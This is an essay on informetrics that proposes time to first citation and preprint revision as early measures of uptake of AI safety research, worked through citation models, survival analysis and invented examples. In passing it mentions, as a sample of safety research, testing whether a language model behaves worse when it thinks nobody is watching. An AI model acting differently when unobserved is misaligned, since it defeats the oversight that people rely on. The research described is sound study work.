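# Time to first citation and preprint revision as early signs of which AI safety results the field absorbs

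## What the two measures record, and what absorption means

Time to first citation is the interval between a paper's first public appearance and the first later work that cites it. Preprint revision is whether, and when, the authors replace the paper with a new version. Anyone can read both from public records within months of the paper's appearance. Both measures belong to informetrics, the statistical study of scholarly publishing. They could also help show which results of AI safety research, the work aimed at preventing harm from AI systems, the field takes up and how soon.

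Suppose a funder has paid for thirty safety papers this year and has to decide next spring which lines of work to continue. Total citations, the usual measure, come too late for her. Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *The Journal Impact Factor*, found that physics papers receive only 16% of their thirty-year citations in the first two years, and biomedical papers 15%. AI papers gather citations faster, but still not fast enough for her. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences and found that those that reach 25 citations now take about 700 days on average to do so, down from about 1,150.

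*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) describes a trade-off between accuracy and timeliness in choosing how long to wait before counting citations. Time to first citation favors timeliness the most, so it gives less information about a paper's impact than a longer count would. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,527 papers submitted to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Half of them drew four or more citations in a 16-month window, so at least half had a first citation by then.

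There is also some evidence that an early first citation predicts more citations later. *The relationship between usage and citations in an open access mega journal* (2019) compared articles first cited before the fifth month, the median, with the rest. After two years, the early group averaged 12.1 citations and the others 6.46. Part of that gap exists by definition, because every article in the early group has at least one citation. A citation total is also only a rough measure of what the funder wants to know.

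### Citations, databases, preprints and versions

A citation is a reference in one document to another, usually listed at the end. A citation database collects these references so that a reader can look up a paper and see which later works cite it. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, date the idea to 1963, when Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations. Its successor, Web of Science, had almost no competitors until Scopus and Google Scholar arrived in 2004. OpenAlex, a free and open database, followed in 2022.

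These databases hold different numbers of references, which matters more for a first citation than for a total. Borrego and Urbano cite a comparison of the same 16.8 million publications in three databases, in which OpenAlex held 586 million references from them, Web of Science 725 million and Scopus 727 million. Missing a few citations barely changes the total for a paper with 500, but if a database misses a paper's only citation, it will show the paper as uncited. Separate records for versions of the same paper can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues warn that OpenAlex may undercount some highly cited papers because it counts different versions separately, so a citation to the early copy of a paper may never reach the record of the later one.

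The early copy is usually a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, formal peer review (checking by other experts, arranged by a journal or conference). AI researchers usually post preprints on arXiv, a free server launched in 1991. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, and nine described preprinting as a norm in their community. Many said they now post earlier than they used to. One language-processing researcher used to wait for acceptance before posting. His main conference had required two months of anonymity before submission, with no preprints or tweets, but later dropped the rule.

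Computer science relies more on conferences than on journals for peer review, and a typical AI paper goes to arXiv around the time its authors submit it to a conference. More than a quarter of the ICML submissions that Su and colleagues studied were on arXiv before the submission deadline, and more than half were there before the authors saw their reviews. Most preprints eventually pass peer review. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, matched 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 with later publications and found a peer-reviewed version for about 77%.

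Citations therefore often begin months before the conference meets. Li and colleagues considered using time to first citation in their own study but set it aside because preprints had shortened it so much. This is a good objection to measuring from the conference, but a much weaker one to measuring from the day the preprint appears. Preprints can also be cited without ever appearing at a conference. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, found that journal articles increasingly cite preprints that no journal ever published.

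Each preprint on arXiv also has a public version history. The first version is v1, its replacement is v2, and so on. Each version is dated, and older ones stay readable. A new version number alone shows only that the authors changed something. Under the rules in arXiv's *Submission Version Availability*, an erratum, an expanded edition, a translation and a complete withdrawal each create a new version. A second help page, *To replace an article*, lists typical reasons for a replacement, including added references, corrected typos and a revised argument. arXiv asks authors to give their reason in a comments field.

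### Safety research and capability research

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defines safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. One example is an experiment that checks whether a language model behaves worse when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more efficiently. For example, a new training method might let a model solve more programming problems with the same amount of computing. Some work belongs to both categories, such as a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully. Silva describes the definition as a design choice, and other studies define safety research differently, so anyone comparing results has to state which definition they use.

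### Four events under one word

People who say that a field has absorbed a result may mean any of four things. Other researchers may have noticed it, meaning that they know of it and mention it. They may have used it, so that their own work depends on the method, the data or the finding. They may have tested it, by rerunning the experiment or trying it on different models. Or someone may have corrected it, by finding an error and changing the public record. Strictly, absorption covers only use, testing and correction, all of which require notice first. These three need not happen in that order. For example, a popular method can spread through dozens of projects before anybody checks that it works.

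Citation studies tend to treat being cited and being used as the same thing. Su and colleagues argue that when many researchers cite a paper, the idea has been "noticed, scrutinized, and found useful enough to inform further work". That seems a fair guess for a paper with hundreds of citations, but a single citation is too little evidence for it. Egghe (2000), in *A Heuristic Study of the First-Citation Distribution*, wrote that an article moves from "unused" to "used" at its first citation, but "used" here means only that somebody put it in a reference list.

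A first citation is evidence of notice. It may also be evidence of use or testing, but somebody has to read the citing paper to find out. It could even be a correction, if the first outsider to write about the paper found a mistake in it. A revision can show correction, or testing when the authors add an experiment that a reviewer demanded, but it doesn't show that anyone else has used the result.

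The absence of a citation or revision is harder to interpret than the presence of one. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) followed Italian biology publications from 2001. Of these, 66.7% had been cited by the end of 2003 and 77.8% by the end of 2008, so about one in seven of the papers cited by the later date were still uncited at the earlier one. A paper that stays at v1 is just as ambiguous, since its authors may have ignored an error or may have had none to fix.

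### One paper's first year

Suppose AI safety researchers build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers the model internally represents as false. They submit a paper on it to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The 2026 NeurIPS calendar set the paper deadline for 6 May, the release of reviews for 22 July, decisions for 24 September, the final copy for 6 November and the conference for December. The researchers post the paper on arXiv two days after the deadline.

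| Date | What happens | Kind of event | Time to first citation | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 (day 0) | The authors post the paper | None yet | Clock starts | v1 |
| 19 June (day 42) | The same authors build on it in a follow-up paper | Use, by its own authors | 42 days, if self-citations count | No change |
| 3 September (day 118) | An outside group lists it in a background paragraph | Notice | 118 days, if self-citations do not count | No change |
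| 9 November (day 185) | The authors upload the accepted copy, with an extra experiment that a reviewer wanted | Testing, on a small scale | No change | v2: the paper now counts as revised |
| 20 January 2027 (day 257) | A second group builds the detector into its own system and cites the paper | Use | No change | No change |
| 12 March (day 308) | A third group repeats the experiment on newer models; the detector catches half as many false answers | Testing | No change | No change |
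| 20 April (day 347) | The authors find a flaw in their original test and post a lower figure | Correction | No change | v3: the paper already counted as revised |

A paper's time to first citation can be measured with or without self-citations, and the choice matters. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that self-citations made up an average of 55.61% of citations to the 255 papers first cited within six months of publication, and 41.98% for the 463 papers first cited in months seven to twelve. The earliest citations are the most likely to come from a paper's own authors, who already accept its results.

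Whichever time the analyst picks, it is final by early September. The events that would interest the funder most, the use in January and the failed replication in March, come later and don't change it. Both are in the citation database, but a measure that stops at the first citation leaves them out. The revision rate, the share of preprints with at least one later version within a stated time, likewise ignores everything after the first revision. It counts this paper as revised in November, when a routine upload added one experiment, and the correction in April doesn't change that. If the third group had put its replication on a forum or a company web page instead of in a paper, even the database would probably have missed it.

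### The hypothesis

The claim to test is that the field takes up and revises safety results more slowly than capability results. This would mean that uncited safety papers receive their first citation at a lower rate than uncited capability papers of the same age, and that a smaller share of safety preprints than capability preprints is revised within the same period after posting.

One reason to expect the first half to hold is that safety research has had few people to do the citing. Across the ten conferences that Silva examined, safety accounted for 34 accepted papers (0.5% of the total) in 2020 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, so a safety paper from 2020 appeared among far fewer safety papers that might cite it than one from 2025. Another reason is that the researchers keep to themselves. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*,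 analysed 6,442 papers on safety and on AI ethics and put homophily, the tendency of like to link with like, at 83.1%. But a close community may read its own members' work promptly, so safety papers could get quick first citations from other safety researchers while the people who build AI systems ignored them.

A gap would support the hypothesis if it persisted between papers posted in the same months and submitted to the same conferences, after self-citations are removed. For revisions, the gap would have to appear in changes to results, because a difference in total version counts could come from publishing habits alone. Many authors upload a new copy when a conference accepts their paper, so if safety researchers submitted to conferences less often, their preprints would have fewer second versions even if they fixed their mistakes just as promptly.

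Equal or faster uptake of safety work would count against the hypothesis, as would a gap that disappeared when similar papers were compared. One half of the hypothesis could also hold without the other. Safety papers might draw their first citations as soon as capability papers did but be revised less often afterwards. That might mean that errors were going uncorrected or that there were fewer errors to correct, and version counts could not show which. Better evidence would come from cases like the invented detector's, where a replication fails and the authors either post a new version or leave the old one unchanged.

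## How time to first citation is calculated

For a single paper, we subtract one date from another, which gave 118 days for the invented detector paper, excluding self-citations. A group of papers is harder because some will have no citation yet. If nine of the funder's thirty papers are still uncited next spring, she can't average all thirty times, and much of the history of the measure concerns how to handle papers like those nine.

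### From a journal average to a whole curve

In 1986 Schubert and Glänzel proposed the mean response time, an average of how long a journal's articles take to receive their first citation. Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, in *Better late than never?* (2003), call it the first simple indicator of citation speed based on the succession of citations, and say it used a five-year observation period starting with the year of publication. The established alternative was the immediacy index, the average number of citations a journal's articles receive in the calendar year they appear. Glänzel and Moed, in *Journal impact measures in bibliometric research* (2002), say that index is distorted by publication delays, how often the journal comes out and how fast the database indexes it. An article published in December also has almost no time to be cited that year. A five-year window is much fairer, but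 it means waiting a long time for the result.

Glänzel returned to the problem in 1992 and treated the wait as a random quantity that is infinite for a paper nobody ever cites. An ordinary average that includes an infinite wait is infinite. According to Egghe, Glänzel used harmonic means, which are calculated from the reciprocals of the waits and can be finite even when some waits are infinite. For example, waits of one year, two years and forever have reciprocals of 1, 1/2 and 0, which add up to 1.5, so their harmonic mean is 3 divided by 1.5, or two years.

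A single average still doesn't show how first citations are spread over time. Rousseau (1994), in *Double exponential models for first-citation processes*, modeled the share of articles with at least one citation at each time after publication. He assumed that the rate at which uncited articles receive first citations falls exponentially with age, reasoning that scientists remember recent work best and that newer findings supersede older ones. The share of cited articles then levels off below 100%. Under the constant rate he started with, every article would eventually be cited, which doesn't happen.

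This version fitted citations to Russian library science periodicals well. It failed on the 1,803 papers that the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published in 1975, for which Rousseau counted citations in later issues of the same journal, excluding self-citations. That curve was S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening. To fit it, Rousseau wrote a second equation that multiplied the rate by the share of articles already cited. He reasoned that readers who see some of a journal's articles in reference lists become more likely to notice the rest.

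Rousseau gave a thin rationale for the extra factor, though Egghe complained that it had none. Egghe's stronger objection was to having two equations. An analyst has to look at the shape of the data before choosing a theory of how the data arose, and neither equation explains why one field needs the first and another the second.

### Egghe's model

Egghe's own model gets both shapes from one formula, by combining two patterns that informetricians already knew from ordinary citation counts.

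One of them is exponential ageing, in which the number of citations a paper receives each year is a fixed fraction, *a*, of the number it received the year before. This fraction is called the ageing rate. After *t* years, the paper has received a share 1 − a^t of all the citations it will ever get. If *a* is 0.672, that share is 33% after one year and 55% after two.

The other pattern is Lotka's law, which Alfred Lotka published in 1926 to describe how many papers scientists write. Applied to citations, it holds that the number of papers with *A* total citations is proportional to 1/A^L, where *L* is Lotka's exponent. If *L* is 2, papers with ten citations are a hundredth as common as papers with one, and a higher *L* makes highly cited papers rarer. Summing over all totals from *A* upward shows that, among papers cited at least once, the share with at least *A* citations is 1/A^(L−1).

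Now take a paper that will end up with *A* citations. By time *t* it has A(1 − a^t) of them, and Egghe places its first citation at the moment when this product reaches 1. The papers with a first citation by time *t* are therefore those whose eventual total is at least 1/(1 − a^t). With *a* at 0.672, that threshold is 3.05 citations after one year and 1.82 after two, so the heavily cited papers come first and the rest follow as the threshold falls. Putting the threshold into Lotka's share gives (1 − a^t)^(L−1). The last step is to multiply by *g*, the share of all papers that anyone ever cites:

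F(t) = g(1 − a^t)^(L−1)

Here F(t) is the share of all papers, cited or not, that have received a first citation by time *t*.

Egghe tested the formula on data from Gupta and Rousseau (1999). Their paper, *Further investigations into the first-citation process*, traced by hand the citations to 418 articles on theoretical population genetics from 1973. By the end of 1987, 282 of the articles had been cited at least once. Egghe set *g* to 0.68 to match that final share and used a statistics program to fit the other two values, which gave *a* = 0.672 and *L* = 2.536. For the first year, the formula gives 0.68 × (1 − 0.672)^(2.536 − 1) = 0.68 × 0.180 = 0.12.

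| Years | Share with a first citation, Egghe's formula | Share with a first citation, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9% |
| 2 | 27% | 26% |
| 3 | 39% | 43% |
| 4 | 48% | 49% |
| 5 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 66% | 64% |

(Egghe's own observed shares run slightly higher, with 27% after two years, because they imply a total of 415 articles instead of 418.)

The match is close. Egghe reports an R², the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, of over 0.99. But some of that closeness is to be expected, because nearly any rising curve will track a cumulative total. Rousseau had obtained 0.97 for a curve that plainly missed the S-shape of the chemistry data, and concluded that R² was the wrong test.

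Setting F(t) to 0.5 and solving for *t* gives a median time to first citation of about 4.3 years across all the articles. If the analyst drops the articles that nobody ever cites, *g* disappears from the formula and the median falls to about 2.5 years. The counts match both medians. The 209th of the 418 articles got its first citation in the fifth year, and the 141st of the 282 cited ones got it in the third.

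Both figures slightly overstate the time since publication, because year 1 in these data is the calendar year of publication. An article that appeared in November 1973 was out for only a few weeks of year 1, and the average article was out for about half of it.

### Why the curve is sometimes S-shaped

Shortly after publication, 1 − a^t is almost proportional to *t*, so F(t) grows roughly as t^(L − 1). If *L* is more than 2, the exponent is above 1, so the curve starts nearly flat and steepens before levelling off. If *L* is 2 or less, the curve is steepest on the first day and flattens from then on. When *L* is exactly 2, it has the same shape as the ageing curve.

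In the model, early first citations go to papers that eventually collect many citations. When *L* is high, few such papers exist, so few first citations arrive early. The curve is steepest when a^t equals 1/(L − 1), which for the genetics articles is about 1.1 years after the start.

The yearly counts are consistent with such a bend but can't confirm it. Gupta and Rousseau found 38 first citations in 1973, 72 in 1974 and 69 in 1975, a slow start followed by a steeper rise. The short first year would produce the same pattern without any bend in the underlying curve. The bend is clear in the chemistry data, which are in two-week steps, and Egghe's fit to those data gave an *L* of 3.641. An analyst would need dates in weeks or months to see the early part of the curve for AI preprints.

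The rule about 2 also depends on citations starting to decline immediately. Egghe and Ravichandra Rao (2001), in *Theory of first-citation distributions and applications*, proved a more general version, in which any ageing curve can replace 1 − a^t. They regard a lognormal curve, in which a paper's citations rise before they fall, as more realistic. With lognormal ageing, the first-citation curve is S-shaped even when *L* is exactly 2. An S-shape alone therefore can't show whether highly cited papers are rare in a field or whether its papers take time to become known.

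### What the formula cannot forecast

The Russian library science data suggest that fitting the curve to a young group of papers is an unreliable way to estimate *g*, the share that will ever be cited. After 16 years, about 30% of the 549 articles from 1960 had been cited. Rousseau's first equation implied that the share would eventually reach 37.5%, and Egghe's formula implied 48.6%, though both had an R² of about 0.97. Two curves can agree closely over the observed years and then diverge, and for safety papers posted this year, nearly all of the curve is still unobserved.

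Egghe's model also has no randomness. Two papers with the same eventual citation total receive their first citations equally soon after publication, so a quick first citation perfectly predicts a large total, whereas in real data it is a much weaker predictor. In 2001 Quentin Burrell proposed a model in which each paper receives citations at random, at a rate that differs between papers and declines with age. Ageing and chance leave some papers uncited forever, so the analyst doesn't have to set their share by hand.

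Burrell (2002), in *Will this paper ever be cited?*, used a model of this kind to study the probability that a paper with no citation by a given age will ever get one. The genetics counts give a rough estimate for one field. Of the 239 articles still uncited after three years, 43% received a citation by 1987, as did 30% of those uncited after five years and 9% of those uncited after ten. The three-year result is similar in the much larger set that Glänzel and colleagues studied, about 450,000 papers from 1980. Sixty percent had a citation by the end of 1982 and 78.5% by 2000, so nearly half of the papers uncited at the end of 1982 got one later.

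### Papers that are still waiting

Statisticians call a paper censored if it is still uncited when observation ends. Its time to first citation is unknown but longer than the time observed. The term comes from survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. For every paper, the analyst records a follow-up time and a marker for whether the paper has been cited. The follow-up time runs from publication to the first citation or, if there is none, to the last day of data.

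The standard way to draw a first-citation curve from such records is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It requires no formula for ageing and no guess about the share of papers that will never be cited. Suppose six papers went online at different times. Four were first cited one, two, two and four months after posting. The other two were still uncited when the data ended, one at three months old and the other at six.

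| Age in months | Papers uncited and under observation just before | First citations | Fraction that stay uncited | Estimated share uncited since posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 (one paper leaves observation) | 3/3 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 6 | 1 | 0 (one paper leaves observation) | 1/1 | 25% |

At each age, the analyst takes only the papers that are still uncited and under observation, calculates the fraction that stay uncited, and multiplies it by the previous estimate. After month 2, the estimate is 5/6 × 3/5, or 50%. The paper last seen at month 3 counts in the denominator through that month but not afterward. At month 4, one of the two remaining papers is cited, so the estimate falls to 25%.

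Cruder methods give different answers. Dropping the two uncited papers gives an average wait of 2.25 months and wrongly suggests that every paper is cited by month 4. Counting both as permanently uncited puts the uncited share at 33%, but this treats a paper followed for only three months as if it had been followed for six. The Kaplan–Meier figure lies between these two results. It assumes that the paper last observed at month 3 was as likely to be cited afterward as the papers still being followed.

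For preprints, that assumption is about posting dates, because the papers with the shortest follow-up are the newest ones. If papers posted this autumn attract citations faster than those posted last spring, the older papers are a poor guide to when the newer ones will be cited. Estimating a separate curve for each half-year of posting reduces the problem.

The estimated median is the age at which the curve reaches 50% uncited, which is month 2 here. If the curve never gets that low, we can conclude only that the median is longer than the period observed.

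### The first-citation hazard

The Kaplan–Meier curve shows the share of papers still uncited at each age. The first-citation hazard is the rate at which those papers receive their first citations at that age. In the invented example, five papers were uncited at the start of month 2 and two of them were cited that month, so the hazard was two in five, or 40% a month. More exactly, the hazard at age *t* is the probability that a paper uncited at that age gets its first citation in the next short interval, divided by the interval's length, as that length approaches zero.

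The hazard differs from a count of first citations because the number of uncited papers keeps falling. The genetics articles received the most first citations in their second year, 72 compared with 69 in the third. But 380 articles were still uncited at the start of the second year and only 308 at the start of the third, so the hazard rose from 19% to 22%. It then dropped to 10% in the fourth year.

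*Time to First Citation Estimation in the Presence of Additional Information* (Nane, 2015) estimated the hazard of a first citation for 1,202,371 Web of Science publications from 2000, of every type and field. By the end of 2013, 62.6% of them had a first citation, leaving about 449,000 censored. Nane measured time in months and excluded self-citations, defined as citations from works that shared an author with the cited one. The hazard rose until 24 months after publication, fell steeply until about 50 months and then flattened at a low level.

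That curve spikes at the beginning and middle of each year, partly because the database often gives January or July when it lacks the real month. Nane also left out publications first cited before their official date, which can happen when a journal is slow to publish. Leaving them out matters little for journals in 2000, but if AI papers were timed from their conference dates, many would have been cited before then, and excluding them would remove the papers cited fastest. The 24-month peak doesn't carry over to AI, because the ICML submissions that Su and colleagues followed were cited sooner.

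Nane objects that most earlier work fixed the shape of the curve in advance. For example, van Dalen and Henkens's study of demography papers assumed a Gompertz hazard, which changes exponentially with age. Such a hazard can rise or fall throughout, but it can't rise for two years and then fall. The falling rate in Rousseau's first equation has the same mathematical form, so the objection applies to it too. More generally, Nane argues that a formula that suits one field and year may fail on another, and cites Rousseau's need for two equations as an example.

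The narrower version of this criticism doesn't apply to Egghe's formula, because with the genetics values its hazard rises to a peak at about 1.8 years and then declines. But the formula's three parameters limit the shapes its hazard can take, while Nane's estimate could take any shape that the data from over a million publications produced. The funder has a few dozen papers, so an estimate like Nane's would be very jagged, and a formula might be the better choice.

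### Comparing groups with the Cox model

To find out whether one kind of paper waits longer than another, analysts usually turn to a model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972. It splits the hazard into two parts:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …)

The baseline hazard, h₀(t), describes how the rate of first citation changes with a paper's age and can take any shape. Each *z* is a characteristic of the paper, such as its number of authors, and each β measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the hazard. For a characteristic that a paper either has or lacks, exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that, at any age, uncited papers with the characteristic receive first citations at 80% of the rate of otherwise similar papers without it. If half of the papers without the characteristic are still uncited at six months, about 57% of those with it will be (0.5^0.8).

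The model can estimate the hazard ratio without an estimate of the baseline hazard because it uses only the order in which papers receive their first citations. Suppose three of the six invented papers are safety papers, with a hazard ratio of 0.5. When the first citation arrives in month 1, the chance that it goes to a safety paper is 1.5 out of 4.5, or one in three, whatever the baseline hazard was that month. The software repeats this calculation for every first citation and finds the ratio that makes the observed sequence most likely. Censored papers count as candidates for a first citation until observation of them ends.

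This simplicity depends on the ratio staying the same at every age. In Nane's data, that assumption held reasonably well for types of collaboration. Papers from international teams had a higher hazard than papers from a single institution, but both hazards peaked at 24 months. The assumption failed for fields. Biochemistry had a much higher hazard than mathematics at first and a lower one after five years, so a single ratio would average biochemistry's early lead with its later deficit. The same could happen with safety papers if, for instance, a small community cited them quickly and everyone else cited them slowly. An analyst should therefore plot the two hazards before reporting one number.

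### Averages that leave out uncited papers

The simplest summary is the mean wait among papers that have been cited, but it makes recent groups look faster because it leaves out papers still waiting for a first citation. Counting the publication year as year 1, the 179 genetics articles cited by the end of 1975 had an average wait of 2.2 years. By the end of 1987, the average for all the genetics articles cited by then was 3.9 years. This increase didn't require a change in the field's habits, since the later average included slow articles that were still uncited in 1975.

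Averaging over only the papers that have been cited will make papers from 2025 appear to be cited faster than papers from 2020, even if they aren't. This error matters for the hypothesis about safety research because safety papers are newer on average, given how fast their share of conference papers has grown. If safety papers take longer than capability papers to receive a first citation, a mean over cited papers from the whole period could hide the difference.

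Giving every paper the same window, as the mean response time did, makes the groups comparable but misses first citations that come after the window closes. Glänzel and colleagues found that 76% of the 1980 papers cited by 2000 received their first citation within three years, so a three-year window would have missed the first citations of the other 24%.

Several indices of citation speed have the same weakness in less obvious forms. *The citation speed index* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) adapts the h-index, the number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. A group of papers has a speed index of 12 if 12 of its papers were first cited at least 12 months ago and the rest no more than 12 months ago. This index is biased toward old papers. A paper first cited five years ago, five years after it was posted, contributes 60 months, while a paper posted two years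 ago and cited in its first month contributes only 23.

Egghe, Bornmann and Guns (2011) corrected this in *A proposal for a First-Citation-Speed-Index* by including the publication date. Each paper's score is the longest wait in the group minus its own wait, plus one, so papers cited sooner score higher. If h is the h-index of these scores, the speed index is 1 divided by (longest wait − h + 1). For three papers that waited one, two and three months, the scores are 3, 2 and 1, h is 2, and the index is 1/2. If the third paper waits six months instead, the index falls to 1/5.

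Uncited papers have no obvious rank in such a list, so Egghe and colleagues leave them out. If the third paper has no citations, the longest wait becomes two months, the scores are 2 and 1, h is 1, and the index is back at 1/2. The group therefore looks faster while its slowest paper is uncited than it does after that paper's first citation. Omitting uncited papers did little harm when Egghe and colleagues tested the index on three psychology journals, where only two articles had gone uncited for a decade. In a group of preprints from the past year, it could affect most of the papers.

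The index also depends on how many papers the group contains. Egghe and colleagues applied it to manuscripts that a chemistry journal had accepted or rejected, and the longest wait for a first citation was 77 months in both groups. The 878 accepted manuscripts scored infinity, the highest possible value, which required at least 78 of them to be cited in the month they appeared, and 86 were. A group of 30 papers with the same longest wait could never score above 1/49, however quickly the other 29 were first cited.

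## What makes a first citation come early or late

A long wait for a first citation can mean that nobody found a result useful. It can also mean that the authors worked alone, that the wait was measured from an early date, or that the field had stopped growing. These other causes can make equally useful sets of papers look different, or hide a real difference between safety and capability research.

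### How long papers wait

Waits vary a great deal between studies, partly because the studies measured them differently.

| Papers | Clock starts at | Citations from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,088 computer systems papers from 50 conferences in 2017 | Publication | Google Scholar, checked monthly in the first year and less often later | Average wait of about 9 months among cited papers; 57% uncited after 6 months, 24% after 12 months, 1.5% after 5 years |
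| 6,841 articles in the open-access journal *Scientific Reports*, 2012–2014 | Publication | Scopus, monthly for two years | Median wait of 5 months among cited papers |
| 6,041 Italian biology publications from 2001 | Calendar year of publication | Web of Science, checked every 31 December | 14.6% cited by the end of 2001, 50.7% by the end of 2002, 66.7% by the end of 2003, 77.8% by the end of 2008 |

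The first row comes from *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers*, the second from *The relationship between usage and citations in an open access mega journal*, and the third from *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy*.

Half of the biology publications had a citation by the end of 2002, when they were about 18 months old on average. That is more than three times the median for *Scientific Reports*, but the gap is weak evidence about biology because the journal's articles appeared over a decade later and the two studies used different databases. The *Scientific Reports* median excludes 373 articles that had no citations, but including them would barely change it because they made up only 5% of the total.

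The Italian study covered eight disciplines in the same way, which allows a fairer comparison. Among publications cited by the end of 2008, physics was the fastest, with 70% cited by the end of 2002, and mathematics was the slowest, with 38%. But many physics publications had no citation by the end of 2008. When uncited publications are included, physics falls behind chemistry, since 57% of all chemistry publications had a citation by the end of 2002, compared with 47% in physics.

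### Authors who cite themselves

Authors can cite their own paper sooner than outside researchers can, because they don't have to find it before using it in new work and publishing that work. In the computer systems study, most citations in the first few months were self-citations, and outside citations became the majority only about a year after publication. In the less-cited half of papers, nearly all early citations were self-citations. After five years, self-citations averaged 24% of a paper's total.

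If self-citations count, time to first citation depends heavily on how soon the authors write their next paper. The nine-month average for systems papers includes self-citations, and the study suggests that the first outside citation may come a few months later.

A larger team has more people who might cite its paper in their own next one. Suppose each author has a 5% chance each month of posting new work that cites the paper. With two authors, the chance of at least one self-citation in a month is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With five, it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This exaggerates the difference, because co-authors often write their next paper together, but the larger team still has the higher chance.

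Li and colleagues found that the average number of authors per paper at two general AI conferences rose from 2.5 in 2000–2004 to 4.5 in 2020–2024, but they didn't test whether papers by larger teams were cited sooner. In Nane's data, papers by international teams had a higher first-citation hazard. Self-citations can't explain this, because the study excluded them. Collaboration may help, perhaps because each author has colleagues who hear about the work, or international teams may write papers that more people want to cite.

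### The starting date and the preprint head start

The invented detector paper received its first outside citation 118 days after posting, about three months before its conference in December. Its time to first citation would therefore be negative if measured from the conference.

Preprints also seem to bring citations forward in fields that rely on journals. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (Aman, 2013) compared journal articles that had an earlier arXiv preprint with articles in the same journal that had none. In the *Journal of Theoretical Biology*, the articles with preprints received their first citation one month earlier on average. The difference was six weeks in *Annals of Mathematics*, ten weeks in *Advances in Mathematics* and twelve weeks in the *Journal of Mathematical Analysis and Applications*.

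An article with a preprint can get its first citation sooner after journal publication than a similar article without one, yet still go uncited for a long time after posting. Suppose an article is posted as a preprint six months before its journal publishes it and is first cited four months after publication. A similar article without a preprint is first cited five months after publication. Measured from publication, the preprinted article was cited a month sooner, but its first citation came ten months after posting. An analyst who times one group of papers from posting and another from publication could easily mistake the difference in starting dates for a difference in uptake.

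The preprint itself may not cause the head start, since authors who post preprints may be better connected or work on more popular problems. The computer systems study has the same weakness. Google Scholar found a free copy after an average of 3.8 months for papers cited within six months, compared with 5.6 months for papers that took longer to be cited. Free access may have sped up those early citations, or authors may have been quicker to share the papers that attracted the most interest.

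### When the database catches up

A citation also has to reach the database before an analyst can count it. The computer systems study recorded when Google Scholar first showed a citation, so its nine-month average includes the time Google Scholar took to process the citing paper. Two papers briefly showed citations and then went back to zero. Scopus had no record of 123 of the 2,088 papers.

An analyst can avoid some of this delay by using the date of the citing paper instead of the date the database added it. The delay then matters only for recent months. Suppose the database takes two months to add new papers, and she downloads its records on 1 April. A paper posted in October and first cited on 20 February will look uncited. If she treats it as uncited until 1 April, she overstates its wait for a first citation. If she ends observation on 1 February, she correctly records the paper as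 censored on that date.

The delay in recording citations causes the largest error for the newest papers, because the missing weeks are a larger part of their history. Since safety papers are newer on average, leaving the delay uncorrected would make them seem to be cited more slowly than capability papers even if both were cited equally fast.

### The supply of citing papers

Citations have to come from somewhere. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers this year and 1,500 next year, and each of next year's papers makes four references to this year's. That gives 6,000 citations to share among 1,000 papers, or six each. In general:

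average citations per paper = references per citing paper × (citing papers ÷ citable papers)

This formula counts only references to the citable papers. If the field were a hundred times larger, with 100,000 papers followed by 150,000, the average would still be six. A larger field has more authors who might cite a paper, but also more papers for them to choose from. Growth raises the average because it increases the number of citing papers relative to the number of citable ones.

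An average doesn't tell us how many papers have no citation, because a few popular papers could take most of the total. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2008), in *Modeling a Century of Citation Distributions*, dealt with this by treating first citations as a lottery. If citations fall at random and average *x* per paper, the share of papers that receive none is e^−x. Real references mostly don't fall at random, so they assumed that only a small fraction of them, β, do:

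share uncited after two years = e^(−β × references ÷ papers)

In the formula, "papers" means those published in a given year, and "references" means all references that appear from then until two years later. Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to 25 million papers from 1900 to 2006, excluding self-citations. They found a β of about 0.014 in the natural sciences and engineering and 0.016 in medicine. With a β of 0.014, roughly one reference in 71 behaves as if it went to a paper chosen at random.

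The table below uses this value for some invented fields. Papers have 30 references each, except in the last row.

| Field | Papers this year | Papers in the next two years | References per paper from this year | Uncited after two years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 1,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 43% | 20 months |
| Constant size, ten times larger | 10,000 | 20,000 | 60 | 43% | 20 months |
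| Growing by 40% a year | 1,000 | 3,360 | 101 | 24% | 14 months |
| Shrinking by 20% a year | 1,000 | 1,440 | 43 | 55% | Over 24 months |
| Constant size, 45 references each | 1,000 | 2,000 | 90 | 28% | 13 months |

For the constant field, the calculation is e^(−0.014 × 60) = e^−0.84 = 0.43. The median waits also assume that citations arrive evenly within each year. Making the field ten times larger changes nothing, but growth of 40% a year cuts the median wait by about six months. Longer reference lists have a similar effect to growth.

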